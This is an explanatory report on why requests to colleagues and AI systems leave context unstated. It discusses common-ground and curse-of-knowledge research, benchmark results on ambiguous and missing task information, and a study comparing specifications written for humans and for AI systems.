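# Unstated Context: Why AI Systems Deliver Something Other Than What People Meant

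## What is left out when a person hands over a task?

Unstated context is everything that bears on a task but is missing from the words and files a person hands over with it, such as who will use the result, what it is for and which conditions it must meet. People leave context out of almost every request, whether to colleagues, contractors or, more recently, AI systems that write, analyse and program. This usually does no harm, but sometimes the person gets back competent work that is not what they meant. Psychologists, team researchers and computer scientists have each studied part of why this happens.

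Suppose a manager asks an AI system to "put together a summary of the customer interviews for Thursday". The request leaves out five things the manager knows. The summary is for the finance director, and its purpose is to help decide whether to drop a product. It must fit on one page, omit customers' names, and exclude the March interviews, which are void. The manager also has not decided whether the summary should include a recommendation.

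The *intent* is the result the manager wants, including any unstated conditions. The *request* is the sentence and the interview files, and the *deliverable* is the finished document that comes back. A request is *underspecified* when several deliverables would satisfy it but the person who made it would accept only some of them.

The manager's request is badly underspecified. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the five settled facts leaves just two possibilities, such as one page or longer, or names in or names out. Then 2⁵ = 32 kinds of summary fit the manager's words, and only one is what the manager meant. A receiver who guesses each point correctly four times in five, independently, has a 0.8⁵ chance of producing that one, or about 33 per cent. Real guesses are not independent (a receiver who works out that the finance director will read the summary will probably also keep it short),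 so the true figure could be much higher. Still, a receiver who is good at guessing each point can have a poor chance of getting them all right.

### Four kinds of unstated content

People leave these six matters out of a request for different reasons. The grouping below is this report's own, not an established taxonomy, and the boundaries between groups are not sharp.

The manager leaves out some facts, such as who the reader is and what the work is for, because they assume the receiver already knows them. If everyone around the manager has been talking for weeks about the finance director's decision, the word "Thursday" implies both facts to the manager, who doesn't notice leaving anything out.

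The manager left out other things they knew because they did not think of them while writing, not because they judged that the receiver already knew. If asked, the manager would confirm at once that the March interviews are void. The same is probably true of the rule about customers' names, which is so familiar that nobody states it.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Each of the five facts fits in a short sentence, so none fully belongs here, but the page limit comes close. The limit is the easily stated part of the manager's sense of what this particular finance director will read and believe, such as how many complaints make a pattern, or whether a customer's own phrase helps the case or looks like padding. The manager could pick the right page out of a pile without being able to write down the rule for picking it.

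The manager left nothing out about the recommendation, having not yet decided what it should be. Neither a longer request nor a better memory would have supplied the answer. Even a direct question may only lead the manager to make up an opinion on the spot, which is a problem for any method of finding out what people want.

Which of these kinds a fact belongs to can vary from person to person. A manager who threw out the March interviews yesterday will still have that decision in mind, but may not mention it, assuming that others already know.

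### Common ground, and when people stop checking it

The manager relies on what psychologists of language call *common ground*. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people hold mutually. For knowledge to be mutual, both people must have it and each must know that the other does. If a colleague has heard about the March interviews but the manager doesn't know that, the interviews are not yet common ground, and a careful manager would still mention them.

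*Grounding* is the process by which people add to this stock by exchanging signals to check that one has understood the other. Clark and Brennan divide it into two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last words as a question, and he confirms them before she answers no. In their analysis, the man had uttered his question at the start but had not succeeded in asking it until she showed that she understood it. The evidence can be as slight as a murmured "uh huh", a reply that fits what came before, or continued attention.

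Understanding is never perfect, so according to Clark and Brennan, partners stop checking and move on once both believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) had earlier used the phrase "well enough for current purposes". The criterion is stricter when more is at stake. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, because every digit matters. Two partners can also have different criteria. A five-year-old may be satisfied that he understands the rules of a game well before his father is satisfied that he does.

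Suppose the manager had made the request to a colleague, who answered, "Sure, Thursday morning?" That is decent evidence that the colleague has understood the sentence, so the manager has good reason not to check further. But in grounding, as Clark and Brennan describe it, people establish that they understand what one of them has presented. Neither person has mentioned the March interviews, so the colleague can't mishear them or look puzzled about them. The two can agree on what every word of the request means and still expect different documents.

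The medium matters too. Face to face, a speaker can see the listener frown and stop. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, among them whether the partners can see each other and whether a message arrives as the sender produces it. Email has only two of the eight: the reader can reread the message, and the writer can revise it before sending. Changing speakers takes more effort by email, so people try to do more in each turn, and the reader has to imagine the sender's circumstances. Typing a task to an AI system is similar, although the reply comes much faster.

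Research on teams has a related idea, the *shared mental model*. This is a picture of the task, its goal and its parts that team members hold in common and use to anticipate what the task and their teammates will require. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, used it to explain how expert teams coordinate while barely speaking. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 19 correlations from 1,363 groups and found that teams whose members had more similar models performed better, with a correlation of .33 after correction for unreliable measures. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found a similar correlation of .35 across 107 studies that also covered teammates' knowledge of who knows what. The correlation ranged from .22 to .42 depending on the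 kind of team. These correlations don't show how much the shared picture causes the better performance.

The idea differs slightly from common ground, because teammates can hold matching pictures without either knowing that the pictures match. A manager and a receiver in that position would do fine on Thursday, but partly by luck.

### Missing details and ambiguous ones

The manager's sentence is also ambiguous in places. "Thursday" might mean this week's or next week's, and "the customer interviews" might mean the latest round or every round on file. These ambiguous details differ from missing ones, which the sentence doesn't mention at all.

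Ambiguity is much easier for the receiver to notice than missing information. A careful reader can see that "Thursday" has two readings, but nothing in the sentence points to the March interviews. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a study of how language models seek information, explains that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are visible, but missing information leaves no trace, and a model can silently assume a value for it and answer with confidence. Consistent with this, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that AI research agents mostly answer underspecified queries without recognising that anything is missing.

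Researchers define "underspecified" differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reserves the word for requests with missing information and treats ambiguity as a separate problem. *LHAW* (2026), a test built from long tasks with some information deliberately removed, does the same and adds that users may not know which details the task needs. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses the word more broadly. Its taxonomy of underspecified questions includes those that lack an expected component, those with a word or name that could refer to several things, and those with an expression whose general meaning is clear but whose level of detail is not. "Summary" is an example of the last kind. The broader definition is convenient here because the manager's request has all of these faults.

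In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how AI systems handle both ambiguous and missing information. They adapted 48 computer tasks and prepared seven versions of each. One version was complete. In each of the other six, either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five AI models attempted every version three times through each of four harnesses (the software that manages what a model sees and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if it met the full original intent, including any restrictions the request no longer mentioned. With complete information, the systems succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs.

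| What was unclear | Success, ambiguous | Success, missing | Estimate with questions answered, ambiguous | Estimate with questions answered, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 3.2% |

In the observed results, a missing detail always did more damage than an ambiguous one. This comparison overstates the harm of missing details a little, because the agents' questions got no reply, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask would usually leave the work undone. The two right-hand columns show Huang and colleagues' estimate of the results if the questions had been answered. For each run that included a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. With that adjustment, a missing goal does slightly less damage than a vague one,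 presumably because a missing goal is hard to overlook.

Missing constraints rank lowest either way. The zero is partly a result of the design, because an agent can follow an unmentioned rule only by luck or very good judgement. It is more telling that the systems completed the work in 77.5 per cent of these runs, about the same share as with full information (77.0 per cent), but they broke a restriction in every completed run. The rule about customers' names is this kind of constraint, and a summary that ignored it would still look finished.

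### Why leaving things out normally works

Writing more, as the manager could have done, is not always the best way to make a request. Clark and Brennan start from two maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice: be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires but no more so, and be brief. They argue that real conversation works slightly differently, following what they call the principle of *least collaborative effort*. People try to minimise the work that both partners do, from the first utterance to the point where both accept it. It often takes less work overall for a speaker to offer something imperfect and let the listener help mend it than to compose a flawless sentence alone.

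The manager's sentence is a good request when it goes to an assistant who has sat in on every meeting about the product. The assistant already knows who will read the summary and why, and remembers what happened in March. Spelling all this out would waste both people's time, and might even mislead the assistant, who would wonder what had changed. But a contractor who started that morning would need those details, so the same sentence would be a poor request. The quality of the request depends on how much context the two people share, and the manager goes wrong by overestimating it.

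This explanation best accounts for why people leave out the reader and the purpose. It fits the manager who forgot about March less well, because the manager was acting as though the request were complete more than holding a mistaken belief about the receiver. It doesn't apply to the undecided recommendation, which has nothing to do with sharing.

Brevity also saves effort only when wrong guesses are easy to correct. In conversation, the listener's next remark reveals a wrong guess, and the speaker can correct it in a few words. When someone hands over a task, the next thing they see may be the finished work, with the wrong guess already built into it. Speakers who know they are unsure whether their listener will understand a phrase say it with a rising tone and pause for confirmation before they go on. The manager could do the same in writing by asking whether the receiver knows that the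 summary is for the finance director. But people check in this way only when they feel some doubt, and several biases in how people judge what others know tend to remove that doubt.

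## Why do people think they have said enough?

The manager may well reread the request before sending it, but does so already knowing who the summary is for, what it is for and what went wrong in March. To the manager, the request therefore seems to describe one particular document, although 32 kinds of summary fit it.

The mistake has three steps. The manager first interprets the words using everything they know, because that interpretation comes fastest. Because it takes no effort, they assume the words would be clear to anyone. They may then remember that the receiver knows less and become less confident in the request, but usually not by enough. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, call the starting point an egocentric default, meaning only that people begin from their own perspective. The paper treats the later adjustment as a separate process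 of correction. Correction takes time and mental effort, so people do less of it when they are short of either or see no need for it.

Few people now know the idiom "the goose hangs high", which makes it useful for studying the first two steps. Keysar and Bly (1995), in *Intuitions of the Transparency of Idioms*, told one group that it meant the future looked good and another that it meant the future looked gloomy. They then asked which meaning a listener who had never learned the idiom would be more likely to hear in it. Each group chose the meaning it had just learned. The words can't suggest each meaning more strongly than the other, so learning a meaning must have made it seem the more natural one.

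Researchers have described several mistakes of this kind, which popular accounts often treat as one. The *curse of knowledge* is a failure to predict what less-informed people will think. The *illusion of transparency* is the belief that one's feelings and intentions are more obvious to others than they are. *Egocentric interpretation* happens when a listener takes the speaker's words in the sense that fits the listener's own view of the situation. The first two affect the manager, and the third affects whoever receives the request.

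### The curse of knowledge

The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) coined the term in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. Economic theory usually assumed that well-informed people could predict the judgments of less-informed people and profit from the difference. In market experiments, the economists found that informed participants couldn't ignore what they knew, even when ignoring it would have made them money. They expected experts who set prices for the public to make the same error. For example, a shopkeeper who can tell good cheese from bad would charge too much for the good and too little for the bad, forgetting that customers can't tell them apart as well.

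They built on earlier work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), who found that people who know how an event turned out think it was more predictable than it was. His participants couldn't accurately reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the outcome. So although the manager once didn't know that the March interviews were void, that doesn't make it much easier to imagine a receiver who still doesn't know.

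One explanation is that people find it hard to set aside what they know. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) studied speakers who could see an object that their listener couldn't. If a speaker sees two triangles and the listener sees only the smaller one, calling it "the small triangle" makes little sense to the listener and hints that there is a larger one. Speakers sometimes made this kind of slip, and did so more often when the experimenters told them to keep the hidden object secret.

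Familiarity may also play a part. In *A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge?*, Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017) showed students some questions without the answers. Those students later gave higher estimates of how many people would know the answers than students who had not seen the questions before. If so, the manager could overestimate how many people know about the March interviews just because the subject has come up so often.

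The best-known illustration is a tapping game from Newton (1990), *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, a doctoral dissertation at Stanford. One person chose a song from a list of 25 familiar ones and tapped out its rhythm, and another tried to name it. Tappers predicted that listeners would name about 50 per cent of the songs, but listeners named about 3 per cent. A tapper hears the melody and the words in their head, while the listener hears only knocks. People cite the game, with some reason, as evidence for both the curse of knowledge and the illusion of transparency, since the tapper misjudges both what the listener has to go on and how much of the tune the taps convey.

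A gap that large shouldn't be taken as typical. Tapping removes pitch and words, which are most of what makes a song recognisable. Ordinary sentences convey far more of what the speaker means, and the errors in the speech experiments below are much smaller. The tapping study also never appeared in a journal.

Another well-known result has been hard to reproduce. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, told Yale students about a girl called Vicki, whose violin was moved by her sister Denise while Vicki was away. Students who knew where Denise had put it were more likely to think that Vicki would look there first, especially if the new place was plausible. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments with large samples, could not reliably reproduce the finding, and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size first reported.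 They suggested that researchers may need to reconsider how much the effect matters in real life. The violin study is therefore weak support for any claim about everyday requests. The studies of communication are separate evidence, since they compare what speakers expect listeners to understand with what listeners do understand.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the curse of knowledge by telling people about it, asking them to think harder about the other person's perspective, and paying them for accuracy, but none of these has made it smaller. If that is right, advising the manager to "think about what the reader doesn't know" may achieve little, because the manager would still have the same knowledge in mind.

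### Speakers who think their meaning is obvious

The illusion of transparency originally concerned feelings. In *The Illusion of Transparency*, Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) found that people who felt concern or alarm overestimated how apparent it was to observers. They offered this as a partial explanation for why bystanders fail to act in emergencies. Each person tries to look calm and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. These bystanders aren't trying to communicate their alarm, so the finding doesn't show what happens when people do try to get a meaning across.

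Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers overestimate how well they are understood, using 40 pairs of speakers and listeners. Speakers read out sixteen ambiguous sentences, trying to convey one particular meaning of each, and then judged whether the listener had understood that meaning. Twelve of the sentences had ambiguous grammar. For example, "Angela shot the man with the gun" could mean that either Angela or the man had the gun. In the other four, a single word had two senses, such as "letter" in a sentence about a typist without her glasses. The experimenters warned speakers that the sentences were ambiguous.

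Listeners misunderstood 39 per cent of the sentences. When they misunderstood, speakers thought they had understood 46 per cent of the time. When listeners did understand, speakers wrongly thought they hadn't only 12 per cent of the time. These figures imply that speakers expected to succeed with about 72 per cent of the sentences (0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.72), but they succeeded with 61 per cent. Schonwlad's news report for the university, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes the 46 per cent as the failure rate among sentences that speakers thought they had got across. That can't be right, because it is incompatible with the other two figures.

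Speakers overestimated themselves less when the ambiguity lay in a single word. Schonwlad reports Henly's explanation that the speakers realised no tone of voice could show the listener which kind of letter they meant. People can apparently correct for an obstacle when they notice it. The manager has no such cue, because nothing in the request draws attention to the March interviews.

In a second experiment, observers who knew what each speaker meant listened to recordings of the speakers. Unlike the speakers, they didn't systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood. This suggests that the curse of knowledge isn't a complete explanation, since observers and speakers had the same knowledge. Keysar suggested that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they picked the numbers themselves. If so, a colleague who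 knew everything the manager knows might still be a better judge of how well the request will be understood, because the colleague didn't write it.

Keysar and Henly's speakers could use their voices, but Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, studied people who were writing. Someone who writes a sarcastic email hears the sarcasm when reading it back, so it seems obvious, but the recipient sees only the words. The study found that people were too confident of conveying sarcasm by email and took too little account of the medium's limits. Recipients were also too confident that they had read the tone correctly. The email writers are closer to the manager's position, but their emails lacked only tone and still contained the relevant words.

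### An extreme case

Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether speakers overestimate how well they are understood even when they have very good reason to doubt it. They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing, and sat each pair back to back. The speaker said twelve ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express anger that someone was late or suspicion of an affair. The experimenters chose the intended meaning at random and gave both partners an incentive to succeed. After each phrase, the speaker judged whether the listener had picked the right meaning, and whether someone who knew no Chinese could pick it from a recording. The experimenters then played the recordings to 120 native English-speaking Americans who knew no Chinese, and gave them the phrases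 and possible meanings in English.

| Experiment | Success speakers expected | Success listeners thought they had | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, tapped songs | about 50% | – | about 3% |
| Keysar and Henly, ambiguous sentences | about 72% | – | 61% |
| Lau and colleagues, Chinese listeners | 70% | 85% | 44% |
| Lau and colleagues, American listeners | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time in both Mandarin conditions. The Americans did better than that, presumably because tone of voice conveyed some of the meaning. Speakers were right to expect them to do better than chance, but overestimated how much better.

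Lau and colleagues conclude that people are not sensitive enough to the lack of a shared language. The speakers' estimates only partly support this. Speakers expected the Americans' success rate to be 20 points lower than the Chinese listeners', but the actual gap was only nine points. If anything, they overestimated how much the lack of a shared language would matter. They still overestimated how well the Americans would do because they had such high expectations for all listeners.

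The listeners' overconfidence needs a different explanation from the speakers', because listeners don't know the intended meaning and so can't be subject to the curse of knowledge. Lau and colleagues suggest that general overconfidence may contribute, since people seldom get complete feedback on how well they have understood. Confidence was also a poor predictor of accuracy on individual phrases, with an average correlation of only .17 for the Chinese listeners and .23 for the speakers.

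### Friends and spouses

Worrying less about misunderstandings with people one knows well seems natural, and Savitsky and colleagues tested whether it is wise. The participants were 60 students, who came in pairs that knew each other well, and later 24 couples who had been married for an average of 14.4 years. In each session, two pairs sat in a circle, facing away from one another. One person said ten ambiguous phrases aloud, and the other three each chose from four possible meanings for each phrase. The speaker then guessed how many phrases each listener had understood. Nobody received feedback.

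The students expected their friends to do much better than the strangers, but the friends did only slightly better, by a margin that could have been chance (p = .09). Married speakers were more confident that their spouse would understand them than that a stranger would (6.27 against 5.00 on a ten-point scale), but the spouses' accuracy did not differ significantly from the strangers'. With only twelve sessions of married couples, the experiment could easily have missed a small real advantage. The evidence for the bias is that the speakers' expectations were large compared with any such advantage.

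Savitsky and colleagues think people try less hard to correct for a friend's different perspective because they assume it resembles their own. Something similar seems to happen with languages. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and Mandarin speakers did the reverse. Listeners were more confident with the language closer to their own, which explained at least part of the difference.

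Closeness can also help people communicate. Savitsky and colleagues point out that a friend may feel freer to ask what someone means, and that a chef and a sous-chef may understand each other very well in the kitchen. Problems start when people expect to be understood just as well on a subject they don't share. A colleague who has worked with the manager for years may know the product thoroughly but not how the finance director likes to read. The manager could easily overlook this and explain less than they would to a new contractor.

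### Listeners also start from their own view

When speakers leave something out, listeners might still work out what they must mean. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tested a simple case in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*. A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots that held objects, and the director told the participant which objects to move. Some slots had backs, so the participant could see what was in them but the director couldn't. In one trial the participant could see three candles, the smallest of which was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two that he could see.

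The participants knew this because they had practised on the director's side of the grid. An eye tracker showed that they still looked at the hidden object more often when it fitted the instruction than when it was something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. In trials with a matching hidden object, they reached for it 23 per cent of the time and moved it 17 per cent of the time. Even when they chose the correct object, the median time they took to settle on it rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds.

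Only 20 people took part, and they might have lost track of which slots the director could see. Keysar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 40 people, who hid the objects themselves just before each trial. They still reached for the hidden object in 20 per cent of trials. But they took some account of the director's view, because they looked more at the objects both people could see before the crucial instruction. Keysar and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether knowing what the other person sees narrows the search from the start or only helps people correct a mistake afterwards.

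Savitsky and colleagues repeated the task with pairs of friends and pairs of strangers, and found that listeners moved the hidden object in 24 per cent of trials with a friend and 15 per cent with a stranger. They were about equally likely to glance at it (63 and 65 per cent), but were slower to correct themselves with a friend. This is some of the better evidence for a default followed by a correction, because closeness affected the correction but barely changed the default.

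In *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, Hawkins and Goodman dispute what the original experiments show about listeners. Keysar and colleagues' director followed a script, and Hawkins and Goodman argue that its crucial instructions were uncooperative. They compared scripted speakers with speakers who chose their own words. In their view, listeners make mistakes in this task because they reasonably expect the speaker to be helpful, and the script breaks that expectation. A director who can see that some slots are closed off knows that the listener may see other candles, and so has good reason to describe the right one more fully.

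This is a serious objection to the claim that listeners are bad at taking another person's perspective, but it doesn't help the manager. If listeners count on speakers to say enough, a speaker who says too little will mislead them, however well they reason.

### Is it reasonable to let the listener ask?

Short requests also have a more charitable explanation, which follows from the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker who gives a rough version and waits for questions may be sensibly saving both partners work. Questions and corrections are common in conversation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research in which people stopped to fix a problem of this kind about once every 1.4 minutes. Even Keysar and colleagues accept part of this explanation, suggesting that listeners can start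 from their own point of view because their partners will usually catch the errors.

Savitsky and colleagues' phrase game and the Mandarin study help separate saving effort from overconfidence, because listeners couldn't ask questions. Speakers who were relying on questions, and knew that none could come, should have predicted less success, and a lower prediction would have taken no extra effort. Speakers still predicted too much success, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation.

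In the phrase experiments, the experimenters supplied the words, so speakers couldn't choose how much to say. The results show that people overestimate how well a given set of words will work. It's plausible that people leave out facts for this reason, since someone who thinks the listener has understood has no reason to go on, but the experiments don't test this.

A defender of the charitable explanation could also say that people learn what to expect from ordinary conversation, where listeners ask questions. Their expectation of being understood may then be right in daily life and wrong only in a laboratory where listeners can't ask. Lau and colleagues partly agree, since they apply their results directly to emails, notes and other messages that get no immediate response, but only tentatively to conversation. But they also point out that their participants knew every phrase was ambiguous,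 a warning that people don't normally get.

Even when listeners can ask questions, they first have to suspect that something is wrong. In the Mandarin study, Chinese listeners thought they had understood 85 per cent of the phrases, but they were wrong about 54 per cent of those. These unnoticed errors covered 46 per cent of all phrases, and listeners misunderstood 56 per cent in total, so if they had asked only when in doubt, their questions would have caught fewer than one misunderstanding in five. The speaker might have caught some of the others, but in about half of all the misunderstandings neither partner suspected a problem. The experimenters had chosen difficult phrases for their ambiguity, so the proportions in ordinary talk could be quite different.

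*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang et al., 2010) studied real end-of-shift handovers between hospital doctors. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the piece of information that the outgoing doctor considered most important, though both thought the handover had gone well. These doctors could talk to each other, the stakes were high, and the point of the conversation was to pass on what the other person didn't know. This is probably the closest of these studies to the manager's situation, although two doctors may disagree about what matters most even when they understand each other perfectly.

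Sometimes the reply itself is misunderstood. Lau and colleagues describe a Mr Y. Bassok, who telephoned a travel agent to book a ticket. When she asked for his first initial, he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised the mistake, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out his surname. She took the last two letters for "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

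How much all this matters depends on how often the receiver asks. Let *c* be the cost of stating a fact in the request, *p* the chance that the receiver doesn't know it, and *r* the chance that a receiver who doesn't know it will ask. Let *q* be the cost of answering the question, and *w* the cost of fixing a deliverable based on a wrong guess. Leaving the fact out is the cheaper choice only when

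p × [r × q + (1 − r) × w] < c.

Suppose the manager would need half a minute to mention the March interviews and one minute to answer a question about them, and would lose an hour if the summary included them by mistake. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the receiver doesn't know to leave them out. If a receiver who doesn't know always asks, the manager spends an average of 0.2 minutes answering, which is less than the half minute needed to mention the interviews, so the short request is better. If the receiver asks only one time in ten, the manager loses an average of about 10.8 minutes. With these invented figures, leaving the fact out saves time only if the receiver asks at least about 97.5 per cent of the time.

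The manager can therefore go wrong by expecting questions that never come, or by misjudging *p*, the chance that the receiver doesn't know about the March interviews. The curse of knowledge leads to the second mistake. A manager who correctly expected few questions would still leave out the interviews if they put *p* below about 0.9 per cent. People may well be that sure of a colleague who was there in March, but it is less obvious that they would be as sure of an AI system.

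## Do people make the same mistake with an AI system?

People may overestimate an AI system's understanding even more than a colleague's. The system replies in fluent sentences and seems to know something about every subject, so the manager may assume it has context that nobody has given it. Alternatively, people may think of it as a machine that follows instructions literally, and so spell everything out. The manager would then write a fuller request for the AI system than for a friend.

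Both answers assume that people say more to a partner they consider less able to understand. Wu and Cai (2026) review a good deal of evidence for this in *A model of rational interlocutors*. Parents telling a story use more full nouns and fewer pronouns with younger children, and adults do the same with people still learning the language. People also reused a computer partner's words more often when a start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced, although it behaved the same way in both cases. The evidence that people add more detail for a machine is weaker. In three experiments, people typed descriptions for a partner presented as either a computer or a human, and they added more unnecessary detail for the computer in only one.

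Wu and Cai doubt that the older results apply to current language models. They think people made extra effort because they believed computers were poor at language, which few people would now believe of a chatbot. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of how people interpret alerts from an AI assistant, similarly argues that people now expect a capable machine to have adapted to them.

But being good at language is different from knowing the manager's situation. Wu and Cai distinguish the beliefs people may hold about how reliably a partner connects words with meanings from those about how much it knows about the world. They add that knowing a lot about the world is not the same as sharing common ground. An AI system could be very good with words, know a great deal, and still not know that the March interviews are void. Under the first expectation, people's opinion of the system's language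 and general knowledge influences how much they think it knows about their own situation.

People may also believe a system can work out what someone means but not expect it to. *Must AI Spell It Out?* describes an experiment in which listeners read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from an adult, although they rated ChatGPT's ability highly. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people judged replies that didn't fit the conversation. Those who believed the replies came from an AI system attributed them to a misunderstanding 455 times, compared with 177 for those who believed they came from a human. These people were receiving messages, not making requests, and the replies were visibly odd, whereas a summary that includes the March interviews would look normal.

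### What professionals wrote for a colleague and for an AI system

The most detailed evidence for the second expectation comes from *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind. The researchers asked 16 professionals to imagine managing a team with a new member, and to write a document describing a project that would keep the new member busy for several months. Each participant chose a project and described it twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system, with 20 minutes for each version. The researchers varied which version came first, then interviewed the participants about the differences.

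The researchers gave no advice on how to write either version. They told the participants that the AI system was competent, used the latest models (at the time Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5), and could run code, search the internet and write documents. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers who already used AI systems for long tasks.

The versions for the AI system averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average of the versions for colleagues. Both kinds usually covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones. The versions for colleagues tended to stop there and invite the reader to work out the rest, while those for the AI system went on to give detailed instructions. Petridis and colleagues compare the first style to handing someone a compass and the second to laying railway tracks. When writing for the AI system, all 16 participants prescribed what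 the output should look like, eight named the sources to use, and about as many set rules for when the system should stop and check in.

A designer planning to renovate his house in San Francisco asked his imaginary colleague to review the city's building rules and their pitfalls. He gave the AI system the same request and added a list of places to look, including the building department, the planning department and social media posts by people who had renovated recently. He said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't know to go to the planning department. A researcher planning a literature review gave her colleague three broad steps and suggested regular meetings. She gave the AI system more than a dozen steps, and in several of them she told it to wait for her approval.

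In the interviews, participants said that an AI system would follow an instruction literally and miss its intent. One engineer worried that if he told it to "use a database", it would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected the system to keep going when it was unsure. They thought it knew a lot but might apply the wrong knowledge, so they tried to control which material it started from.

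Participants also wrote more for the AI system for a reason unrelated to distrust. They thought it could read any amount of text with almost no effort, whereas a colleague's attention was limited. One participant said she would never give a person 5,000 files at once. The difference in length therefore doesn't measure how much less people expect an AI system to understand, since some of it may come from shortening the colleague's version out of politeness.

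The study also has limits that affect how far its findings generalise. All 16 participants came from the researchers' own institution, where staff don't normally pay for the computing they use. They were early adopters with technical jobs, and many were used to writing specifications. Petridis and colleagues expect that people without this background might respond to the same distrust differently, for example by not delegating at all or by giving informal instructions. The lengths also varied widely, with standard deviations of 220 words for the AI versions and 132 for the others. Each person wrote both versions in one sitting, which may have encouraged them to make the two different. The researchers identified the themes by reading and coding the documents and interviews themselves, which is a good way to find out what people believe but not how common those beliefs are.

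The most important limit is that nobody carried out the specifications. The participants said their documents felt complete, but the previous experiments on speakers give little reason to rely on that feeling. Abbaschian lists a related bias, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do until someone asks them to explain it. Writing a specification is a kind of explanation, so it might expose some gaps, but only where the writer tries to fill them in.

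### Why more words may not be the right words

One published pair of specifications shows how a detailed document can still leave things out. A software engineer wanted a program to help people develop ideas for film scripts. His version for a colleague said that the writer and the program should talk aloud, and that the program should be able to look up familiar plot devices on a particular website. His version for the AI system, as Petridis and colleagues print it, mentions neither requirement. It specifies a five-act story structure and lists what the program should produce, but the sample conversation and the sketch of the screen are still marked "to be filled in".

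He may have run out of time or changed his mind about the voice feature. But an AI system could follow every instruction in that version and build a program that works only by typing. His colleague, with the less prescriptive document, would have known not to do that.

Wu and Cai's model helps to explain why distrust doesn't prevent this. In the model, a speaker with a message *m* chooses the wording *u* that gives the highest value of

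log P(*m* | *u*) + log P(*u*).

The first term depends on how likely the speaker thinks the partner is to recover the message from those words. The second is higher for wordings that are easy and natural. Each extra detail lowers the second term, so the speaker adds one only when it improves the chance of being understood by enough to outweigh that penalty. In their illustrations, Wu and Cai set the penalty for a detail at 0.05.

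Suppose the manager thinks a colleague has a 98 per cent chance of knowing which Thursday the manager means, but an AI system has only a 70 per cent chance, and that adding the date would raise either figure to 99 per cent. For the colleague, the gain is log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01, which is too little to justify the effort of adding the date. For the AI system, the gain is log(0.99/0.70), or about 0.35, which is enough, so the manager adds it.

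The March interviews are different. To estimate P(*m* | *u*), the manager has to compare the intended summary with the other summaries that the words could suggest. If the manager never thinks of a summary that includes March, the comparison omits it. The estimate is then too high for both the AI system and the colleague, and mentioning March seems to have no benefit. Wu and Cai don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula if people consider only the alternatives they think of.

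Distrust should therefore help with some kinds of unstated context more than others. A manager who doubts that the AI system knows who the summary is for, or why the finance director wants it, will probably say so. Distrust helps less with facts the manager hasn't thought of, and not at all with the undecided recommendation. A receiver who guesses each of the five settled facts correctly four times in five has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of getting them all right. If the manager states the reader and the purpose, only three facts are left to guess, and the chance rises to 51 per cent (0.8³). Adding instructions about headings, tone and file format doesn't raise the chance, even if they double the length of the request.

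One participant at Google DeepMind tried to cover every gap at once by telling the AI system never to make assumptions. That may help with gaps the system detects, but the gap involving the March interviews is not one of them.

### What people do in other tasks

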